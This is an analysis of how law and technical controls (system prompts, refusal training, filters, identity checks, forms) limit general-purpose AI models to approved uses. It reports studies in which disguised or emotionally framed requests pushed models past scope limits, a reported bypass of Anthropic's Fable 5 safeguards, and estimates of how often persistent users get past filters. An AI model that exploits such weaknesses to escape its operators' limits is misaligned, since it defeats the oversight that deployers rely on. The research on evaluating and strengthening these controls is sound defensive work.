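Large AI developers mostly choose a model's safeguards based on its abilities, whatever products will run on it. *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes two kinds of threshold that companies typically apply in sequence. The first, an "enabling capability threshold", identifies an ability that could make extreme harm possible if the developer deployed the model without further safeguards. Once a model has that ability, the second determines whether training or deployment is acceptable.

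In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI assigned the level based on what the model could do, regardless of how customers would use it. Fortune (2026) reports that the company's policy at that level is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI has also called for mandatory, "capability-based" safety regulation in the United States.

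Supporters of capability testing can point out that a model keeps its abilities when a user evades a filter or a thief copies the weights, whereas a statement of intended use doesn't prevent other uses. Capability testing can also be economical. If testers show that a model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, even with expert prompting, that finding applies to every unmodified copy, and no hospital has to repeat the work. Assessors who looked only at particular uses, such as letter writing or tutoring, would probably never test for this ability, however many products they assessed, because none of those products would need it.

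Supporters of assessing each use can reply that capability testers mostly find what they already suspect. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria, and the median total was 18%. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, because they concentrate on predefined categories such as weapons and cyberattacks. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. The scores rate written commitments, so the companies' practice may be better or worse.

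OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) provides evidence for this reply. It reports that when the company's staff made limited use of a model trained for long tasks, the model failed in new ways that pre-deployment evaluations had missed. The company paused access and used what it had learned to write new evaluations. The failures had appeared only when people gave the model real work in a real setting, much as Khlaaf and Dobbe would expect.

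Capability assessment also depends more on context as models improve. Stelling and colleagues describe three arguments that developers typically use in safety cases: the model lacks a dangerous ability, safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or it is unlikely to attempt the harm. Developers can make the first argument with few details about any product, but OpenAI can no longer use it for Astra and cyberattacks. An argument about safeguards depends on the model's tools, access and monitoring, so it will be different for a letter-writing tool with no internet connection and for an agent that administers a company's network.

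Narrowing the use of the hospital's letter-writer makes it much cheaper to show that the product won't attack computer networks, because engineers can remove the tools and connections an attack would require. It doesn't reduce the cost of finding out whether the underlying model can carry out such an attack. The product is therefore likely to be affordable only if the model's developer tests for dangerous abilities once, spreads the expense over all its customers and shares the results. The developer can't narrow its own work in the same way, because its researchers have to run the model with tools attached to find out what it can do.

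## When does the law treat a stated limit as real?

A stated limit can reduce the evidence a maker must provide, as it did for IDx-DR, whose maker did not have to show that the system could detect glaucoma. It can also take a product out of regulation altogether. An app that diagnoses diabetic eye disease needs FDA authorisation, but an app that encourages people to walk more does not.

The law needs one test for limits stated in an application for approval and another for limits used to claim an exemption. When a maker applies for approval, an assessor reads the limit alongside the evidence and can object if they don't match. When a maker decides that its product is exempt, usually nobody outside the company examines the product before it goes on sale, so the legal test has to be whether the stated use honestly describes what the company is selling. Mistakes about exemption are also more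 serious. If hospitals use an approved product outside its limit 8% of the time, the evidence still covers the other 92%, whereas a diagnostic tool sold as a wellness app may have no evidence for any of its uses.

### Intended purpose in the EU

The EU's AI Act places its most detailed requirements on "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, and affect its safety. Others are high-risk because their use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes recruitment and credit scoring.

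Classification therefore depends heavily on the intended purpose. Article 3(12) defines this as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation. Providers classify their own systems, and national authorities can challenge the result. If one company makes both a chatbot and its underlying model, the Commission's AI Office generally supervises them.

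A tool with a narrow enough function can be exempt from the high-risk rules even in a listed area. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) explains that a recruitment tool may be exempt if it performs only a procedural or preparatory task, such as putting CV contents into a table. A tool that scores applicants will normally be high-risk, whatever its maker calls it, because the score influences who gets the job. Splitting the scoring among several small tools doesn't exempt them, and a system that profiles people is always high-risk. The maker of an exempt tool still has to document its reasoning before launch and register the tool in an EU database.

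Customers can also change a system's intended purpose. Under Article 25, a company that does so takes on the provider's duties if the change makes the system high-risk, for example by turning software that summarises meetings into a tool for scoring job interviews. A company also takes on these duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one that remains high-risk.

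The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, the original provider must still help the new one by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and giving access for testing. But it has no such duty if it has clearly specified that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. The written limit has this legal effect even if nothing prevents the change. The customer could then have to produce a full set of evidence without the documents needed to do so. A separate paragraph requires a written agreement between the maker of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its models and components, so the customer may still get some help.

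Lawyers disagree on whose purpose counts. DLA Piper's review argues that the user defines the intended purpose of a general-purpose tool, because the user decides what to do with it. That is hard to reconcile with Article 3(12), which refers to the provider's intention. A more natural reading is that a customer who changes the purpose becomes the provider, and its own intention then counts. It is also unclear how much use amounts to changing the purpose. A manager pasting forty CVs into the meeting software once is quite different from a company adopting it for all hiring. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

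### Broad products and narrow disclaimers

A general-purpose chatbot is difficult to classify because its provider may not name a particular purpose. Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) addresses this problem. The guidelines will not be binding even when final, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. However, national authorities will probably start from them.

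Under paragraph 12, a system counts as high-risk if its maker presents it as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses. This applies especially when the system is capable of those uses and people will foreseeably try them. A ban in the terms of service does not count as a limit if the maker's examples or general presentation promote the banned use. The maker has to describe any limit clearly, concretely and coherently in all its materials.

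The table applies the draft to three invented products that run on the same general-purpose model. Each could rank job applicants if a user asked.

| Product | What the maker's materials contain | Likely result | Who owes the provider's duties if a customer adopts it for ranking applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office assistant | Terms that forbid use in hiring, and a web page showing a manager drawing up a shortlist with it | High-risk | The maker |
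| Writing assistant | A promise to help with "anything you write", and nothing about hiring | Probably high-risk | The maker |
| Meeting note-taker | A manual, contract and advertisements that all describe summaries of meetings and exclude assessing people | Probably not high-risk | The customer |

The maker of the office assistant would have to remove the web page and check that nothing else in its marketing promotes the same use. The writing assistant is a harder case because its maker has never promoted it for hiring. Under the draft, a maker that says nothing about hiring still takes a risk if its product seems to do everything. The maker could probably fix this cheaply by adding the same exclusion to its contract, manual and website.

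The note-taker's maker does best, although its product has the same abilities as the others. Paragraph 12 requires a consistent description but no technical barrier, so a maker might satisfy it by editing its documents while customers keep using the product to rank applicants. Each customer that repurposes the note-taker becomes a provider and takes on the duties. If 500 customers do so, each owes its own assessment, even though much of the work would be the same for all of them.

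The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, the Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year. It does not appear to have done so by early December.

Makers have time to adjust because the July amendment postponed the high-risk rules. The rules for uses listed in Annex III will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. One reason was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, notes that European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the harmonised standards, on quality management.

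The rules will not cover a system already on the market when they begin to apply, unless its design later changes significantly. But if its maker intends it for public authorities, the maker and the authorities have until August 2030 to comply. A company that launches an office assistant in early 2027 might therefore avoid the rules for some time, though perhaps not if it keeps replacing the underlying model.

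### Where the EU looks beyond the stated purpose

The July amendment also contains two rules under which a stated purpose is not enough to exclude a product. One concerns the safety components of regulated products. Software that only improves convenience or efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. For example, software that shortens waiting times for a lift is not a safety component if a fault would only send the lift to the wrong floor, but it is one if a fault could open the doors between floors, even if the vendor advertises only shorter queues.

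The other rule, which took effect on 2 December 2026, bans AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks it by selling a system for that purpose. It can also break it by selling a general image generator if two conditions hold:

- the system's design, training or abilities make such images a foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical modification
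- the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent them reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report

The provider therefore can't rely on a ban in its terms of service. The lawmakers list usage restrictions as a safeguard, alongside data cleaning, refusal training and filters. They consider safeguards adequate if these match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely. They set no maximum failure rate, so a provider can't be sure how much testing it needs. A customer, by contrast, breaks the legal ban only by using a system for the forbidden purpose, so using a poorly protected generator to make furniture catalogues doesn't break it.

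### How American law decides what a product is for

In the United States, the FDA regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The agency can judge that intent from labels, advertisements and any other relevant source, as it can in cases of off-label promotion. For software, that can include the design.

A maker can stay outside this definition by claiming only to promote wellness. Congress excluded software intended solely to encourage a healthy lifestyle, if it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease, according to Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026). A step counter that promises to keep its user active fits this exclusion. If the maker adds that walking may help reduce the risk of type 2 diabetes, the step counter is no longer excluded. But according to the Congressional Research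 Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*, the FDA generally chooses not to enforce the device rules against such products if they pose little risk. An app that tells users whether they have diabetes is a medical device.

On 6 January 2026 the FDA extended this leniency to some wearable sensors. Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026) reports that the policy now expressly covers non-invasive products that estimate blood pressure, blood glucose or oxygen saturation. Among other conditions, the readings must be used only for wellness, pose no safety risk and not replace an authorised device. A watch that estimates glucose could qualify if its maker sells it to people curious about how meals affect them, but not if its maker sells it for choosing insulin doses. The sensor might make the same errors in both cases, but in the second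 they could lead to a fatal insulin dose.

A different exemption covers some software that supports health professionals' clinical decisions, provided they can check the basis of a recommendation for themselves. Faegre Drinker (2026) warns that the more a program is a "black box" to them, the more likely the FDA is to call it a device. This is a problem for language models, which can give plausible reasons that may not reflect how they reached an answer. The FDA revised its decision support guidance and its wellness policy on the same day. Honigman's *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* concludes that the two documents add some flexibility without rewriting the earlier policies, though some commentators saw them as deregulation.

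As under the EU draft, a maker has to describe a product's intended use consistently. The National Law Review advises makers of wellness products to review their marketing, in-app text, dashboards and notifications together. A notification that tells a user to see a doctor about a high reading could undermine a manual that mentions only fitness.

### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. Users can upload their health records, and the company promises to help them understand test results, prepare for appointments and explore wellness strategies. OpenAI says the product is meant to support medical care, not replace it, and "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment."

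Quincy Martin and Alex Peile reply in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* that the FDA need not accept that statement and can also consider the product's design, its distribution and what OpenAI knows about its use. OpenAI acknowledges that people routinely ask ordinary ChatGPT about their health. Some users will predictably turn to the Health version to save the time and cost of seeing a doctor about, say, a lingering cough. If OpenAI has not built guardrails to stop them, Martin and Peile treat that omission as part of the design, and therefore as evidence of OpenAI's intent. They conclude that the FDA should be obliged to act.

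This argument is weakest where it infers intention from missing guardrails. A company can fail to prevent a use it doesn't want, and by the same reasoning a search engine could count as a medical device. Martin and Peile also report no tests of how ChatGPT Health responds when someone asks for a diagnosis. They list a company's knowledge of actual use as evidence of intent, but don't discuss the FDA's 2021 rule that knowing about off-label prescribing does not by itself show intent. That rule may not help OpenAI much, though, because its users are mostly patients.

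A stronger case against OpenAI starts from what it openly offers. Suppose a user uploads a blood test showing an HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar) of 7.2% and asks what it means. A correct explanation would mention that doctors use 6.5% as a threshold for diagnosing diabetes. The user now has good reason to think he has diabetes, although the chatbot has not formally diagnosed anything. The wellness exclusion seems a poor fit because the answer concerns a disease, while the decision-support exemption is for professionals. OpenAI's position therefore seems to depend on a distinction between explaining medical information and making a diagnosis.

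The FDA has not settled when a chatbot counts as a device. Its August 2026 discussion paper leaves open which generative AI functions qualify, and Covington warns that formal policy could be months or years away. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants the FDA to make clear that its plans do not cover software outside the legal definition of a device.

If the FDA acted against ChatGPT Health alone, OpenAI could withdraw it and let users ask ordinary ChatGPT the same questions, escaping regulation by describing its product more vaguely. Under the EU draft, a vague description has the opposite effect, because a broad product that excludes no uses counts as high-risk.

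### Words, marketing, capability and use

| Rule | Manual and terms | Marketing | What the product can do | What people do with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU definition of intended purpose | Counts | Counts | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| EU draft on broadly presented products | Counts, if consistent | Counts, and can override a disclaimer | Strengthens the case for high risk | Counts if foreseeable |
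| EU ban on sexual images | Not enough to avoid the ban | Not enough to avoid the ban | Counts, together with safeguards | Provider must correct misuse |
| US definition of a medical device | Counts | Counts | Design can be evidence | Can be evidence, within limits |

A company can apply a test based on its wording and marketing before launch, without running the product, but it can also pass that test just by changing the wording. A test based only on capability would close that loophole, but almost every general-purpose model would then count as high-risk, since nearly all of them can rank CVs, and makers would gain nothing by narrowing the uses they claim for their models. Regulators can judge actual use only after launch, when some of the harm may already have happened.

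The ban on sexual images considers both a model's capability and its safeguards, so a provider can sell a capable model if its safeguards work. Lawmakers could extend this approach to hiring or medical advice, but the safeguards would be harder to build. A filter can check a finished image for nudity, but a filter that stops a chatbot from diagnosing patients would have to tell a diagnosis from an explanation of a blood test, which lawyers and regulators have not yet managed to do.

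## Can instructions and filters hold a general-purpose model to its approved use?

A company can pass many legal tests by describing its product consistently, but the description doesn't change what the model can do. Suppose a national health service builds a booking assistant on a general-purpose model and approves it only for arranging hospital appointments and telling patients how to prepare for them. Patients send it a million requests a day, and about 2% fall outside the approved use, such as questions about what a lump might be or requests for help with an essay.

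The health service can use up to seven layers of control to limit those patients' access to the model's other abilities: a usage policy, instructions to the model, training to refuse, filters, a restricted interface, identity checks, and monitoring backed by account closure. Each layer needs its own evidence, so the narrow approval saves money only if the controls are effective and cheap to test.

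### Rules for the user

A usage policy lists what people may not do with a model. Developers make it binding through their terms of service or the model's licence, and can limit a user's requests or close the account after a breach. Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* compared the policies of 30 developers in 2024. The policies commonly banned fraud, harassment and malware, and eight also banned using the models for legal, medical or financial advice.

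Such a policy lists forbidden uses, while an approval names the permitted ones and excludes everything else. The health service could write "appointments only" into its terms, but the patient with the lump has probably never read them and sees nothing wrong with asking. Klyman expects clear policies to deter some misuse even without enforcement, because most users are not bad actors. Such deterrence is more likely to work on companies whose lawyers read licences than on patients.

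Outsiders have had trouble finding out how strictly developers enforce their usage policies. When Stanford researchers examined ten leading developers in 2023, all ten published their rules, but only three disclosed how they enforced them, and only two gave users a reason when enforcing them. Developers can also privately agree to different terms with a large customer, so a regulator who reads only the public policy may wrongly conclude that nobody uses the model in an industry the policy forbids. Disclosure may have improved since 2023, but a policy still can't stop a request from reaching the model.

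### Rules for the model

Developers can also give the model rules in a system prompt, which is text they place ahead of the user's request. They can use it to instruct the model to discuss appointments and refuse everything else. Writing a system prompt takes minutes and requires no model training.

Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024), in *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, tested whether a prompt could keep the May 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama 3 within the FDA's exemption for decision-support software. The prompt told each model to support a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it, and listed giving specific treatment instructions in an emergency as an example of a breach. The researchers asked first about routine prevention, then about an emergency such as a stroke or an opioid overdose, and finally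 added an emotional appeal from an inexperienced doctor. They ran five medical scenarios five times each, giving 25 responses per model to each kind of request.

Neither model's final answers about prevention broke the rules. In the emergencies, all of GPT-4's responses and 52% of Llama 3's broke them by suggesting specific diagnoses or treatments. After the emotional appeal, the figures were 80% for GPT-4 and 36% for Llama 3.

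The advice was clinically sound, although some of it, such as giving intravenous antibiotics, suited only trained clinicians. Telling a bystander to give adrenaline for a severe allergic reaction breaks the rule but may save a life. The prompt was also hard to follow because it required the models to apply a distinction that regulators find difficult. The journal version, *Unregulated Large Language Models Produce Medical Device-Like Output* (2025), again concludes that the models readily gave device-like advice, and suggests that they need regulation if hospitals formally adopt them.

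In a later and much larger experiment with plainer limits, *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler. Each prompt listed permitted and forbidden behaviour, gave examples and supplied a standard refusal. They asked each assistant 50 questions within its scope and 3,351 exam questions outside it, on subjects such as mathematics. They also had another model disguise the exam questions as part of the assistant's job without changing their correct answers. The table gives some of the English results.

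| Model | Answered in-scope questions | Refused plain off-topic questions | Refused disguised off-topic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |

These scores are out of date, since the leading developers have replaced the models, but the differences between models still matter to anyone choosing one for a narrow product. If the booking assistant's 20,000 daily out-of-scope requests had resembled the plain questions, Claude Opus 4.1 would have answered about 970 of them, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model from the same company, about 18,400. A maker with a simple task has good reason to pick a small, cheap model, but can't assume that it follows instructions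 as well as a large one.

Real requests would differ from both kinds of test question. Most patients don't disguise what they want, but a question about a lump may be harder for a model to recognise as off-topic than an exam question about algebra, because it is much closer to hospital business. By further reworking an off-topic coding question, the researchers got even a flagship model to answer it.

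One breach also makes the next more likely. After an HR assistant running on Llama-3.3 answered a disguised question, its refusal rate for other disguised questions fell from 69% to 3%. Testers who treat every request as independent would therefore underestimate leakage in long conversations.

Lei and colleagues found that adding a reminder of the system prompt after the user's request is a cheap partial remedy. It raised Llama-3.3's refusals of disguised questions from 4% to 85%, and the model still answered 98% of in-scope questions. But with the same reminder, Gemma-3 (27B) answered only 37% of in-scope questions, down from 74%. A maker therefore has to test its own combination of model and prompt.

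### Training the model to refuse

A developer can also train a model to refuse off-topic requests, which changes its weights but leaves the underlying abilities in place. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo et al., 2024) calls this goal "scoping" and compares several ways to reach it, using small models that are now old.

- **Fine-tuning** trains the model on example requests and the desired responses. For an off-topic request, the response is always a refusal.
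- **Preference training** shows the model a better and a worse response to each request.
- **Circuit Breakers** trains the model so that its internal representation of an off-topic request no longer resembles the original, which disrupts the answer. Representations of permitted requests stay roughly as they were.
- **A probe** leaves the model unchanged. A small added classifier reads the model's internal activity and decides whether to accept the request.

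In one comparison, the researchers permitted six kinds of language task, such as summarising articles and judging the tone of reviews, and trained a seven-billion-parameter model to refuse mathematics and programming. They then swapped the permitted and refused tasks. In both cases, they also tested kinds of request that were not in the training. In the table, the average before the slash is for permitting language tasks, and the average after it is for permitting mathematics and programming.

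| Method | In-scope requests wrongly refused | Familiar kinds of off-topic request refused | New kinds of off-topic request refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt alone | 10% / 16% | 70% / 33% | 42% / 28% |
| Fine-tuning | 1% / 0% | 95% / 99% | 28% / 52% |
| Preference training | 1% / 1% | 100% / 100% | 54% / 78% |
| Circuit Breakers | 10% / 16% | 100% / 100% | 79% / 96% |
| Fine-tuning, then Circuit Breakers | 7% / 26% | 100% / 100% | 54% / 64% |
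| Probe | 19% / 4% | 100% / 100% | 91% / 93% |

Every method except the prompt alone refused at least 95% of the familiar off-topic requests. A maker that tested its product only on those would greatly overestimate how well it refuses others. In one case, fine-tuning stopped 28% of new kinds of off-topic requests, fewer than the prompt alone did. The probe did much better on new kinds, but it refused 19% of permitted language requests. At that rate, the booking assistant would turn away about 186,000 valid requests a day.

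Fine-tuning improved greatly when the researchers trained on more varied off-topic requests. They recommend starting with fine-tuning or a probe when the training data is varied enough. Circuit Breakers worked better when the data included few kinds of example, and it resisted hostile prompts better, but small changes in the training settings could greatly alter its results.

Most methods worked well with as few as 128 training examples, and could enforce a limit as narrow as summarising news but no other text. Fine-tuning also raised the model's average score on its permitted language tasks from 0.25 to 0.46, on a scale from 0 to 1. A maker might therefore pay for fine-tuning anyway and get some of the scoping as a by-product.

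### Filters and rare requests

A filter is a separate program, usually a classifier, that checks the user's request, the model's answer or both. A filter on requests can stop an off-topic request before the model uses any computing time on it, but it may miss one that is worded to look on-topic. A filter on answers can catch the off-topic answer to such a request, but it may have to hold back text until there is enough to judge. In Weissman and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3 sometimes began to give device-like advice about prevention, which a quick reader could have seen, and then replaced it with an apology, probably because a filter had reacted late.

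Suppose the health service adds a filter that catches 95% of out-of-scope requests and wrongly refuses 1% of the others.

| Daily requests | Total | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the approved use | 980,000 | 9,800 | 970,200 |
| Outside it | 20,000 | 19,000 | 1,000 |

The filter cuts the share of answered requests that fall outside the approved use from 2% to about 0.1%. If the assistant fails on one in 10,000 requests inside the approved use and on 5% of those outside it, the filter lowers the overall failure rate from 11 times the inside rate to 1.5 times. If every answer outside the approved use counts as a failure, the overall rate falls from about 200 times the inside rate to 11 times.

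But a third of the refusals are mistakes, because valid requests outnumber out-of-scope ones by 49 to 1. If each wrongly refused patient phones the hospital and takes up five minutes of staff time, the hospital needs about 100 full-time staff to handle the calls. A stricter setting might catch 99% of out-of-scope requests and wrongly refuse 5% of valid ones. It would let only 200 out-of-scope requests through but turn away 49,000 patients with valid requests.

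Adding this filter to a model that has already learned to refuse would help most if the two make different mistakes. If each misses 5% at random, only 50 out-of-scope requests a day get past both. If the same kinds of wording defeat both, the number could stay near 1,000. In either case, using both layers increases wrongful refusals, to as many as 19,600 a day if each layer refuses 1% of valid requests. Testers have to measure the layers together because separate results don't show how often both will fail.

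### Anthropic's filters

Anthropic uses filters to keep people from misusing its models in a few dangerous fields, while leaving most other uses open. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), requests to Fable 5 on some topics go instead to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Anthropic tuned the filters conservatively in June 2026 to release the model quickly, and accepted that they would catch some harmless requests. The filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A user whose harmless request is caught usually still gets an answer from the weaker model, so the mistake does less harm.

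Within weeks, a technique for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards prompted US export controls. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the model returned in July with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only that technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would block unreported ones.

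The filters also affect legitimate work. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, have identical weights but different safeguards, so comparing them shows how the safeguards affect performance. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a post by the software blogger paddo (2026), cites a footnote in Anthropic's results showing that cybersecurity safeguards lowered Fable's score by 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, although the tasks did not involve cybersecurity. According to the same post, every successful attack in Anthropic's attack tests ran on the weaker fallback model. The fallback limited what attackers could reach, but it also gave the company another model to defend.

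By November, Anthropic had decided that its filters were not good enough for its next models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that the company had paused general release of new frontier models, and delayed some launches, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as saying the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Models already on sale stayed available, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. The company also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. In the same essay, Amodei announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model.

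In the passage that Johnson quotes, Amodei does not give the error rate that the filters must reach, but it would have to fall as misuse becomes more harmful. If a new model makes each successful misuse ten times as harmful, a filter that used to miss 5% of attempts can miss only 0.5% if expected harm is to stay the same. With a given classifier, catching more attempts usually means refusing more honest users. A booking assistant can tolerate more misses because most of its out-of-scope requests are harmless, but its maker still can't assume that a filter adequate for one model will be adequate for a more capable replacement.

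### Forms instead of free text

The health service could avoid much of this work by not letting the model write to patients. Patients would still type whatever they liked, but the model could only fill in a form with a clinic, a date and a time, or choose one of 12 prepared messages. Conventional software would reject anything else, so the model could not send a patient an essay or a diagnosis of its own. With 40 clinics, 60 days and 16 slots a day, it could make at most 38,400 different bookings. Engineers could confirm these limits by inspecting the form and the software around it, without testing the model on off-topic requests.

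They can restrict its tools in the same way. The assistant needs only two tools, one to read the clinic calendar and one to book a slot for the logged-in patient. A cleverly worded request might still lead the model to try to change someone else's appointment, but the booking software would check the patient on that appointment against the login and refuse.

The model can still fill in a form incorrectly. A patient who describes crushing chest pain might get an appointment in three weeks instead of a message to call an ambulance. The health service has to test for such errors, but they fall within the approved use, for which it already expected to need evidence.

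The main drawback is losing much of the flexibility that makes a language model attractive. Patients whose questions don't fit one of the 12 messages have to phone. A homework tutor or a program that writes discharge letters can't use such a form, because its users need free text. Even the booking assistant would lose most of the protection if somebody added a comment box for the model to fill in. UpDoc, the insulin app, compromises by letting a language model hold the conversation while a fixed algorithm sets the dose.

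### Knowing who is asking

Identity checks let a company set different limits for different people. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic offers Fable to everyone, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programmes. An approved security firm can do work that Fable's filters might block, without Anthropic loosening those filters for everyone else.

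Verifying users establishes who they are and perhaps what they plan to do, but not what they will ask the model later. Licensed doctors, for example, still prescribe drugs for unapproved uses. Someone with a stolen login could also pass as a verified user until somebody noticed.

Identity matters more when a company closes the accounts of people who repeatedly try to get past a filter. If the filter catches 95% of attempts and each try is independent, a persistent user has a better than even chance of succeeding within 14 tries. If the company closes the account after five flagged requests, the chance of succeeding before then falls to 23%. But someone who can open ten accounts has a 92% chance, so the rule works only if opening another account is difficult.

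The same rule would also shut out honest people who use the assistant heavily. A receptionist who makes 100 valid requests a day would get about one wrongful flag a day and would lose the account within a week. Someone should review the flags before an account is closed. At one minute each, the booking assistant's 28,800 daily flags would take 480 hours to review. The health service could reduce that by reviewing only accounts with an unusually high share of flags, though it might then miss people who spread their attempts out.

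Monitoring answered requests helps reveal whether leakage has changed. If reviewers read a random sample of 10,000 answered requests, they should find about ten outside the approved use. If they find 40, the filter has probably become less effective, or patients have started asking for something new. By then the assistant will already have answered those patients. Reviewers would also be reading people's medical concerns, and Klyman warns that close monitoring to enforce a usage policy could violate users' privacy without adequate data protection.

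### When the weights are public

Most of these controls run on the company's computers. If a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can run the model on their own machines without the controls.

| Layer | What happens to it in a downloaded copy |
|---|---|
| Usage policy | It remains in the licence, but somebody has to discover and pursue a breach |
| System prompt | The user can delete or rewrite it |
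| Training to refuse | It comes with the weights, but further training can weaken or remove it |
| Filters | The user can leave them out |
| Restricted interface | The user can write a different one |
| Identity checks | They no longer matter to anyone who has a copy |
| Monitoring and account closure | The developer sees no requests and has no account to close |

Twelve of the 30 developers in Klyman's comparison published the weights of their flagship models. As of 2024, nobody had tested in court whether developers could enforce the use restrictions in one common family of licences, and few people were paid to enforce them.

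The health service could still build a well-controlled booking assistant on a public model. It would run its own copy behind its own forms, filters and accounts, and patients would have no access to the weights. It could keep the approved version unchanged for as long as it liked. Its evidence would cover only that installation. The developer could not claim that the model itself is limited to booking, because anyone else with a copy could use it for any task it can do.

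## Can a model be built that does only the approved task?

Filters and instructions leave a general-purpose model's other abilities in place for anyone who gets past the controls or downloads the weights. A restricted-domain model lacks those abilities because its developer built or altered it that way. The bone-age reader is one example, since no request can make it write a letter. For jobs that involve reading and writing, a developer can try to get the same result by training a small model on only one domain, extracting a specialist model from a general one, or removing selected knowledge from a general model.

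### Training on one domain alone

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in its training text, so a model that has seen only engineering calculations can't discuss much else. In *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence*, Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should build more models like this for safety-critical work. They reason that, at a given size, a model that covers fewer subjects can devote more of its capacity to each. Its developer can also generate the training data from checked calculations instead of collecting it from the web. Finally, they add up expected harm across all subjects, where the harm for each subject is the chance of a question on it, times the error rate, times the harm an error would do. A model that refuses every question outside its field removes most subjects from that sum.

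Their evidence comes from one model, Mini-Enedina, which has 37.5 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and analyses how machine shafts bend, bear stress and wear out. They trained it on 60,000 problems written in Portuguese, each paired with a program that solves it and the verified results. On 6,000 new problems, every output had the right structure and passed an automatic check of its numbers, though 15% of outputs at the hardest level did not end properly. When they asked about history or literature, the model repeated itself incoherently. Users would notice that, but the harm calculation assumes that the model refuses such questions.

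The researchers did not compare Mini-Enedina with a general model trained on the same problems, or ask an engineer to judge its work. The test problems came from the same generator as the training problems, so engineers who phrase things differently may get worse results. Conventional software had already solved every problem in the training set, so the model mainly adds the ability to start from a problem stated in words, which a test on generated wording covers least.

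Most narrow language tasks require far more knowledge than the vocabulary of the job. The hospital's letter-writing model has to infer that a patient who "goes up scaffolding for a living" should be told about dizziness, and that "daughter back from Lisbon Thurs" affects who will be at home. Training only on discharge letters would teach a model the format, but probably not enough about the world to make these inferences.

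In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) found an extreme version of this problem in an artificial task. They gave small networks strings of ones and zeros in which four switches each selected four other digits. The network had to determine whether the selected digits contained an odd or even number of ones. The target skill was solving the case with all four switches on, which involves 16 digits. When they trained 40 networks on that case alone, none learned it within two billion examples. When they added examples with only one switch on, 27 of 40 learned it, usually within 200 million. The networks apparently learned the four easy problems first and then combined the answers.

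Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and point out that self-driving cars don't need training on a broad range of text. Their result shows that training only on narrow data can make a narrow skill much harder to learn, but not how often this happens in practice.

### Cutting a specialist out of a general model

If a skill needs broad training, a developer can start with a broad model and shrink it. In pruning, the developer deletes parts of the network, such as individual neurons, and then trains what is left on the chosen task to recover lost performance. In distillation, the developer trains a new, smaller model to reproduce the large model's predictions on the chosen task.

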